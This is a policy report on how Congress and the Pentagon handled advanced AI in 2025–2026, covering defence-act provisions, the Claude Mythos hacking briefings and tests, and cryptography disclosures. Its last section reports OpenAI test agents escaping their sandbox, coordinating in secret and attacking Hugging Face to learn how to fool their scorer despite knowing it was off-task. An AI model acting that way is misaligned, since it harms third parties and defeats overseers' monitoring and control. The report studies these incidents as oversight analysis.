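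The timetable is also slow, given that companies release new AI models several times a year. The framework is due almost 18 months after the act became law, and the assessments are due seven months after that. Only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users in the department each year, must be assessed, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. A model that thirty officers used to plan strikes would fall below the threshold, though a mistake in it could matter far more than one in a chatbot with 50,000 users.

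Congress required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major step. Basumallik and colleagues recommended the same requirement for the steering committee, whose members can otherwise work for months without telling legislators anything.

Under section 1534, a task force promotes sandboxes where staff can try out AI. The section's stated purposes are experimentation, training, familiarisation and development, and the task force's main goal is faster adoption. A sandbox would be a good place to teach staff about AI threats, because an instructor could test whether they notice that a model was trained on poisoned data, but the section does not require such exercises.

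### Spies and the AI companies

To protect AI from hostile states, Section 6601 directs the head of the NSA to identify weaknesses in the security and supply chains of AI systems and to write guidance on defending them against theft or sabotage. According to Kraus, the NSA's AI security centre, which Congress had written into law the year before, must do this work.

The idea resembles one in a House bill from June 2025, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Darin LaHood introduced it with fellow Republican John Moolenaar and Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi. MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China. The bill would have had the NSA write an AI security "playbook". Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI* describes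 a document that would identify high-risk weaknesses, set cybersecurity standards and find ways to prevent theft.

The bill went to the House Intelligence Committee. That committee and its Senate counterpart later negotiated the intelligence part of the defence act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The bill is therefore a likely source of section 6601, though their shared subject does not prove it.

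In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they warned AI companies had become a target. Former officials can criticise an agency more freely than its current staff, but they may no longer see its latest secret reports.

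The act had been law for seven months by then. The hearing does not show whether section 6601 was working, because the criticism covered agencies in general and all kinds of technology theft. Guidance is also limited because a company can read the NSA's advice and decide that following it would cost too much. The Pentagon can make security a condition of a contract under section 1513, but only for companies that sell to it.

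### Where the steering committee came from

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the committee's clearest forerunner, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on July 31, 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (AIP, 2025), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists one Democratic cosponsor. The bill has the same co-chairs, report deadline and closing date as section 1535, nearly the same list of members, and much of the same list of technologies to study. These similarities are strong evidence that section 1535 grew out of Rounds's text.

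Rounds wanted an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI, which the final law does not. He asked for a strategy to adopt AGI that included ethical guardrails and new ways to pay for it, such as loans and purchase commitments. The final law leaves out those funding methods but adds the policy on reducing risk, the duty to meet every three months, and the study of how people could override AI. Negotiators kept Rounds's committee and gave it more work on governing advanced AI.

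Moolenaar's much more ambitious proposal of August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have made one Pentagon office responsible for preparing for advanced AI over ten years. The office's staff would have visited AI companies, interviewed their researchers, read their safety plans and judged how well they protected model weights.

The office would also have assessed the risks of "uncontrolled or misaligned" AI. The amendment listed what to look for, including AI that automates AI research, deceives people or only pretends to share its developers' goals. Officials would have run classified and unclassified tabletop exercises on AI crises and written response plans. They would have studied whether the Pentagon should lead a single, highly secure project to build advanced AI. Congress would have received reports and briefings every 180 days.

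Several of these ideas, such as interviews at the companies and plans for an AI emergency, resemble what Gladstone AI and Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because anyone designing an early-warning office might think of both. Moolenaar's amendment would have gone into title II of the House bill, which also contained section 235, one of the provisions that fed into section 1535. Whether or not the amendment and section 1535 are connected, very little of his detailed work on loss of control reached the final law.

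A request in a committee report went further on that subject than the statute did. In July 2025, Representative Pat Ryan, a Democrat, offered report language asking the Pentagon to brief the House Armed Services Committee by January 31, 2026. The briefing was to cover the potential for AGI, "any loss of control scenarios", research priorities and possible regulation. The text is in the committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2025). The request was modest, since it was for one briefing on a long list of subjects, including the cost savings from language models. But officials were asked directly about loss of control, a year before the steering committee's report was due.

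### Documented influence and claimed credit

Early in 2025, the Defense Modernization Caucus of Ryan and Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican, formally invited proposals from industry and academia and set up a website to receive them. An aide told DefenseScoop, for its article *House Defense Modernization Caucus pushes authority and acquisition reforms for fiscal 2026*, that some of the caucus's requests were in the committee's draft, including a briefing on AI across the department and a requirement for a virtual sandbox. The aide did not name the person or company behind either provision.

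In an article celebrating the act, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that it had "directly advocated" for section 1513, helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations, and helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the steering committee. ARI also traced section 1535 to section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill.

A group knows whether it argued for a provision, so its word on section 1513 is fairly good evidence of what it did. It can be less sure whether a section would have failed without its help, because legislators and their aides had other reasons and heard from other people. A dated ARI draft containing words that later appeared in the law would be much better evidence of influence, and so would a public statement from Rounds or another sponsor. The duties on risk and human override that negotiators added to Rounds's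 bill would be the obvious place to look for such evidence.

Rounds had also taken AI fellows paid by outside organisations in 2023, two years before the bill. They could have brought expertise to his office, but this doesn't show who wrote the bill.

Some influence is easier to trace because the documents name a legislator. The July 2025 House package records an amendment by Representative Ronny Jackson to create a National Security and Defense AI Institute. The idea became section 224 of the act. A year later, Jackson asked for a report on the Pentagon's plan to establish the institute, according to a House Armed Services Committee list of amendments for the next bill.

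With Honor (2026), a group that supports military veterans in Congress, published its requests for the fiscal 2027 act in March 2026, before the committees debated their bills. Two of the requests involved AGI. One would require the Pentagon's yearly report on China's armed forces to assess progress towards AGI, and the other would require the head of the Pentagon's AI office to address AGI threats. A Senate Armed Services Committee summary of that chamber's bill lists an extension of the China report to 2032, but that entry does not mention AGI.

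### The Pentagon puts speed first

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after the act became law, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with different priorities. "Speed wins", he wrote, and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" between AI systems and their operators' aims. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The memo also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slowed AI down.

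The case for speed is serious, because American forces could lose people and battles if China fields better AI first while the Pentagon is still working out its rules. But an unreliable system also gets people killed, and an adversary can exploit a poorly protected one. A fast programme still needs someone with the authority to delay a bad model. Kraus expected that the department might carry out the model assessments of section 1533 with less concern for safety than the law's wording suggests.

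Congress and the Pentagon were closer on cybersecurity. Hegseth's definition of responsible AI included using it "securely", which fits sections 1512, 1513 and 6601. But Basumallik and colleagues still expected the department to favour speed when it weighed the costs and benefits of protecting AI.

Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the steering committee on March 3, and his office published the letter the next day in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days and sent a list of questions. He wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, study China's security practices and work out what sabotage of a frontier model might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

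Section 1535 does not list any of those questions, though they fit within its tasks on adversaries. Moolenaar's amendment had included similar ones, such as who China's leading researchers were and how the United States might disrupt Chinese projects. Banks could use a letter to suggest work that the law had left vague, but he could not oblige the committee to do it. His letter also went beyond China, citing experts who expected AI to match or surpass people at AI research.

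By June 30, 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. The act did not require an announcement, so it may have done both. The committee could still fit in three quarterly meetings before the report if it first met in July, or two if it first met in October. Banks stayed interested in the wider subject and wrote to the Treasury secretary in August about federal oversight of unreleased models, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

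President Trump added another set of deadlines on June 5 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The assessment framework under section 1533 is due eight months after that. The Pentagon could therefore buy a generation of models under the new procedures before it finishes deciding how to test them. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would coordinate the two efforts.

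NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a review every year. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it had featured in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier in the year. Yearly reviews could keep the policy current with new models, but they could also give the department regular chances to loosen it, since a directive is much easier to change than a law.

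### The bill for fiscal 2027

Both chambers responded with their own proposed rules for autonomous weapons. The House committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required it to identify the commander responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate committee wanted to put the whole review process into law, with standards for human judgement and testing, a list of prohibited uses, and a central record of incidents. Its version would be harder for a later secretary to weaken, but an unworkable rule would also be harder to correct.

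In other proposals, the Senate committee asked for security standards for AI agents but also wanted the Pentagon to deploy agents "at scale and speed". It ordered an assessment, led by a senior official, of whether people who rely on AI lose essential military skills. The assessment would be a useful check on the department's AI courses, which encourage staff to use the tools often.

The House version provided for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. A staff doctor or logistics officer who saw an AI system make a dangerous mistake could then warn other units that used it. The House Armed Services subcommittee draft also included a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

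In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress) that would have required the Pentagon to review "catastrophic and other significant risks" from its own use of advanced AI. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, offered another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress) to revise the law under which the Pentagon's AI office coordinates military AI work. Members of both parties thus wanted to give the Pentagon more to do on AI, though any member may offer an amendment and many never advance.

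Legislators also worried about whether the Pentagon was carrying out what they had already passed. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found concern in both chambers about how the department had used the flexibility Congress gave it. The Senate bill contained many reporting requirements and would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives.

The Senate committee sent its bill to the full chamber on June 15, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators then agreed on a text, which the House Armed Services Committee released on December 8.

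The research title of the House of Representatives text contains one provision directly about AI security. Section 234 sets up a pilot programme to use software that automatically manages data security for AI systems. Such software finds where an organisation keeps sensitive data, who can access it and how well it is protected. It could help the Pentagon notice that the wrong people had access to a model's training data, but not that someone with permission had poisoned it.

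The training provisions in the same title mainly concern combat practice. Section 224 creates a simulated training environment for operations in the Indo-Pacific, and section 225 sets aside areas for testing and training with small drones. Section 241 requires a plan and report on drone units and autonomous capabilities. Other sections concern who advises the Pentagon. Section 213 gives the department's science and technology board a permanent basis in law, as the Senate committee had proposed, and section 214 makes it easier for the department's experimental research agency to hire experts.

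When the bill was released on December 8, it still needed a vote in each chamber and the President's signature. The previous year's act had gone from agreed text to law in ten days. If Congress kept to that pace, the new act would take effect about six weeks before the steering committee's report was due.

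## Claude Mythos: what Congress was told in private and what became public

The Pentagon took months to carry out the defence act, but Congress heard about a new AI threat within weeks, mostly from the company that built it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. By the middle of June, legislators and their aides had discussed it in classified briefings, a roundtable, a live demonstration and two hearings. The most alarming claim, that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, came from a senator who was repeating what an official had told him.

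### Officials brief the Senate in 2023

On July 11, 2023, about 70 senators attended a classified briefing on AI, the second of three planned. According to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*, the speakers included Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a "candid, wake up call".

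The speakers came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House. AI companies spoke to senators elsewhere, for example at the public hearing where Amodei forecast AI-enabled biological attacks. A briefing by officials alone works well for foreign armies and spies, which the agencies know most about, but less well for a new American model, because the developer learns what the model can do before any official does.

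### The restricted release and the first briefings

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to more than 40 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld some details. Withholding them was responsible, but it made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

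Access within the government was uneven. On April 21, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed it and the Commerce Department on what Mythos could do. The NSA had the model and was using it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. Of the two agencies, only the NSA could therefore report on Mythos from direct use rather than from Anthropic's briefing.

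On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee invited company executives, academics and policy specialists to a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Representative Min's office, describes members worried about Mythos, but also about AI pornography, energy use and federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill people but wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research".

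The panel also included Mark Beall, the Gladstone AI co-founder, who now works for the AI Policy Network. He warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress did not act on national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that voters trusted them, not companies, to provide protection.

A week later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefings covered the companies' new models and what they meant for the security of essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week.

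Separate briefings were sensible because the companies compete. Aides could ask each company the same question and compare the answers. But neither company's account became public, so nobody outside the briefings could correct a mistake.

At a different briefing that week, some members saw how a model whose safeguards had been bypassed could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity panel, said Congress was "light years behind". A demonstration like this makes the danger easy to grasp, but it does not measure how much AI adds to it, because the person might have found the same information without AI.

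### The demonstration and the letter of May 13

On May 13, Anthropic staff ran Mythos live for the committee in a closed meeting so that members could watch it find software flaws and reason about them, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Members asked whether the government was using Mythos and where CISA stood. They also asked about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute over military uses of its models. The Pentagon said that, despite the label, it was using Mythos to find flaws.

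Several of the people with the most influence over the committee's next steps missed the meeting: Ogles; Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat; and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity panel. Ramirez was due to hear about it from staff. Members who rely on a staff summary can learn what the model did, but they can't ask Anthropic to try a harder example.

The same day, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. In the letter, published by Representative Latta's office (2026), they asked for a plan to handle the many flaws AI was about to uncover, and asked what the government would do if someone stole a model like Mythos. Unauthorised users had reportedly already reached Mythos through a supplier's systems.

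The members were careful to attribute the claims about Mythos to Anthropic, but they cited only Anthropic's publications as evidence of the model's abilities. It would have been useful to also cite the independent tests AISI had published in April.

The letter's footnotes cite two August 2025 papers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. One, by Miles Brundage, accompanies the request that the government find and fix flaws before adversaries find them. The other, by Sella Nevo, accompanies a request to consider secure facilities for running models more capable than Mythos. The footnotes don't prove who first suggested either idea to the members, but they are better evidence of outside influence than a group's own account of a private meeting.

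### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an order on frontier models 20 days after the letter. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), overlaps with several of the members' requests but gives leading roles to the Treasury and the NSA.

| What the 35 members requested | What the order did |
|---|---|
| CISA leads the effort to coordinate reports of software flaws | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse for flaws, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director |
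| CAISI and its parent body, NIST, support the testing of models | The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after secret tests; officials consult NIST on the design of the process |
| AI companies voluntarily give vetted defenders early access | Developers and the government choose "trusted partners" together, also voluntarily |
| Officials watch for sudden advances in hacking, in weapons-related science and in AI research | The tests cover hacking only |
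| Congress gets timely briefings on new abilities that affect national security | No such duty |

The letter probably did not cause the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on May 13 that the White House was already considering executive action, and that disagreement over how aggressive new rules should be had delayed it. Officials had also shelved a similar draft in May. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the draft and the final order were both voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, which Gladstone AI had wanted.

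In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, so they got most of the reduction they wanted. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the testers must consult. This fits the members' request for a role for NIST, though the Commerce Department had its own reasons to seek one.

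The 30-day period comes before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before a public release. A developer can decline to take part. If it takes part, the agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they do not have to report anything to legislators.

In a June 26 letter, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its tests of frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA had expertise to offer but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that published tests help companies avoid unsafe models and that other researchers can build on them.

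### A hearing without Anthropic

On June 4 Ogles's subcommittee held a public hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The witnesses, who all testified under oath, came from Google, the security company Corridor, the civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the forum but had no witnesses of their own.

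Chris Meserole, the forum's director, said the latest models were in line with forecasts from more than a year earlier and should not have surprised anyone. Jack Cable, who runs Corridor and used to work at CISA, told members that the models "aren't just hype". He was more worried about repairs, because software makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. Sandra Joyce of Google said her team had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

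These witnesses also had interests. Google builds AI models, and Corridor sells a product that secures AI-written code. But unlike the April briefings, their testimony is public, so a sceptic outside the committee can look up the 6% figure, challenge Meserole's forecast or ask Google for details of the criminal case.

### Senator Warner's claim

The claim about classified systems became public a week later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

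No witness at the hearing could confirm Warner's remark. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee's official page for the hearing, lists a lawyer for a technology trade association and researchers from three policy institutes. Three days before the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter on the committee's website (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that it would include no Trump administration officials. The hearing page has no transcript, so most people know the remark from press reports.

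By then the information had passed from the testers to Rudd, possibly through others, and then to Warner, who put it into one sentence. Each of them could have simplified it. The press then changed it again. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* described a model that had penetrated nearly every classified system in the test, which is a much smaller claim than Warner's words suggest. If the NSA had tried the model on ten systems and it had broken into nine, the article's version would be true even if the government had hundreds of other systems that nobody had tested. IBTimes UK also noted that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

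On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. The model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a red-team test, in which the testers attacked the systems with their owners' permission.

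Exploiting a flaw takes more than finding it. An attacker still has to use the flaw to break in, and other defenses may stop them.

Both accounts could be partly right. The model may have broken into the systems later in the test, or Rudd may have counted a serious flaw as a break-in. Both speakers also had reasons to word their accounts carefully. Warner later proposed that the NSA test new models, and a dramatic example supports that proposal. An intelligence official would not want to tell adversaries that American classified systems were easy to enter.

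Outsiders can be fairly confident that the test took place, because Warner and the official cited by the Associated Press agree on that, and it fits earlier reports that the NSA was using Mythos on its own systems. The model probably also found real flaws quickly. But nobody has published how many systems the testers chose, whether the model started inside the networks, or how much people helped it.

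There is also no public comparison of Mythos with an older model or a team of human testers, which is what a legislator would most need. The case for restricting Mythos is much stronger if only it could have found these flaws. If an older model could have found them in a day, the government's main mistake was not looking sooner.

The day after the hearing, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. Nothing public connects the order to Warner's remark. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to reverse the order. In their letter, which Finley quoted, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They did not dispute the NSA test, but their view suggests that the government should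 have run the same test with other companies' models.

### What the published tests add

AISI gave details that Warner's claim lacked. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking full control requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took full control in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

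On May 13, the day of Anthropic's demonstration to the House committee, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic had also given this version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. People discussing "Mythos" that spring could therefore have been citing results from different versions.

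The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and classified networks ought to be very well defended. The results make a fast break-in by AI more believable in general, but they don't test Warner's claim.

The research group Epoch AI published an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), on June 11, the day Warner spoke. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. A week earlier, Meserole had told the House that there had been no sudden jump. The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because Meserole was comparing the models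 with old forecasts and Epoch AI was comparing them with earlier scores.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other users reported fewer false alarms than with earlier tools, which saves time for the people who check each report.

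The official confirmed that Mythos found flaws within hours in the NSA test, but earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos was clearly better than they were at exploiting flaws, which was the part of Warner's claim that the official would not confirm. The public evidence therefore makes Warner's account plausible but does not support the words "almost all".

Epoch AI's review used some results from the companies' own reports, so it was not completely independent of them. Epoch AI listed the source of each number, which lets readers exclude Anthropic's figures and see what remains.

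### Companies as witnesses

Anthropic knew more about Mythos in April than any legislator, aide or official, and it had the most to gain or lose from what they believed. It chose which examples to demonstrate and which details to withhold. If legislators think a company's models are uniquely powerful, the company may win government contracts and more influence over the rules. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that people's role in finding the flaws was unclear.

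But Anthropic also gave up sales by holding the model back, and AISI's tests supported much of what the company said. If companies stopped briefing Congress because of their conflict of interest, legislators would learn about new dangers later and from people who knew less.

By the middle of May, AISI, the NSA and more than 40 organisations had used the model, and the House committee could have asked some of them to speak. The usual reply to the complaint is that nobody else has access, which was largely true on April 7 but became less true each week. Everyone with access relied on Anthropic's permission, so they might have hesitated to criticise it. The lead maintainer of curl did so anyway, reporting "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

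A live demonstration shows one success, so committee members should also ask the company how often the model failed, what each useful result cost, and how an older model did with the same budget. The 35 House members asked the White House to collect some of this information, including the cost of finding each useful flaw. That figure would have helped resolve Epoch AI's doubt about whether the increase came from the model or the money spent.

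Outside policy researchers can help by presenting a company's claims alongside other evidence. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* drew on both Anthropic's assessments and independent ones when it urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wanted developers themselves to take more responsibility. On June 4 he said companies had to be "careful and thoughtful" about whether people could use their models as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A company that does this will also be the first to know when something is wrong, so Congress would still depend on what the company chose to report.

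### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about an even more sensitive discovery before they told the public. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

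The government had already issued two notices on December 2. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true, since a weakness can be serious even if attackers would need a long time to exploit it, but the public had no way to tell whether they were.

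The conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people. This avoided more confusion, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that the public danger is small.

There is a good case for secrecy here. If the companies published the mathematics, attackers could start work at once, while banks and agencies might need years to replace the affected systems. But secrecy also means most legislators have to decide how urgent the problem is without seeing the evidence. It is unclear whether any legislators heard about it before the public did.

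Even so, the recommended defence is public. It is to switch to NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and which the companies say is not affected by the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make their own switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) concluded that a collapse of encryption was not imminent but noted that the companies still recommended a faster switch. NIST developed the standards to protect against future quantum computers, so agencies needed to adopt them anyway. A committee can ask each agency in public how much of the switch it has finished.

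## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the bills that followed

Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before it briefed Congress, but OpenAI's staff took a week to discover that AI agents the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, House members introduced two bills. One would let the government shut down dangerous models, and the other would make the largest developers accept outside checks. The second bill grew out of a draft that its sponsors had published on June 4, before the break-in.

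### The break-in

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment meant to keep them away from other people's systems. Hundreds of the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, mainly between July 11 and 13. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. The company found evidence against its own agents on July 20 and publicly took responsibility on July 21.

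OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents acted against the company's intentions for days, which fits the usual meaning of loss of control. But staff could probably have switched them off if they had known what the agents were doing, so the failure was largely in monitoring.

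In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic found three such cases since April, in which an outside supplier had wrongly given Claude models internet access, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on his website.

### METR's investigation

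METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that helped Britain's AI taskforce in 2023. In late July it urged AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let METR examine the Hugging Face attack.

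Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data. METR published their findings on August 26, four weeks after the agreement, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day.

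METR and OpenAI had agreed that METR would investigate seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It also left out anything after July 13, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date.

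METR had good access within those limits. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It could not question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers.

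OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the scope and terms of the work. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also said that its investigators knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

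### What the findings added

In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test, but METR found a different main motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any exercise, but they suspected that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included a check on how answers were obtained.

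Guarding test answers better would not have prevented this attack, though a legislator who knew only the first account might conclude that companies should do so. METR attributes the attack to the design of the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

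METR also found that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The agents had been told to use only one specified weakness in each target and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI's report gave less detail about these instructions, and Forlini noted that it left out the specific prompt.

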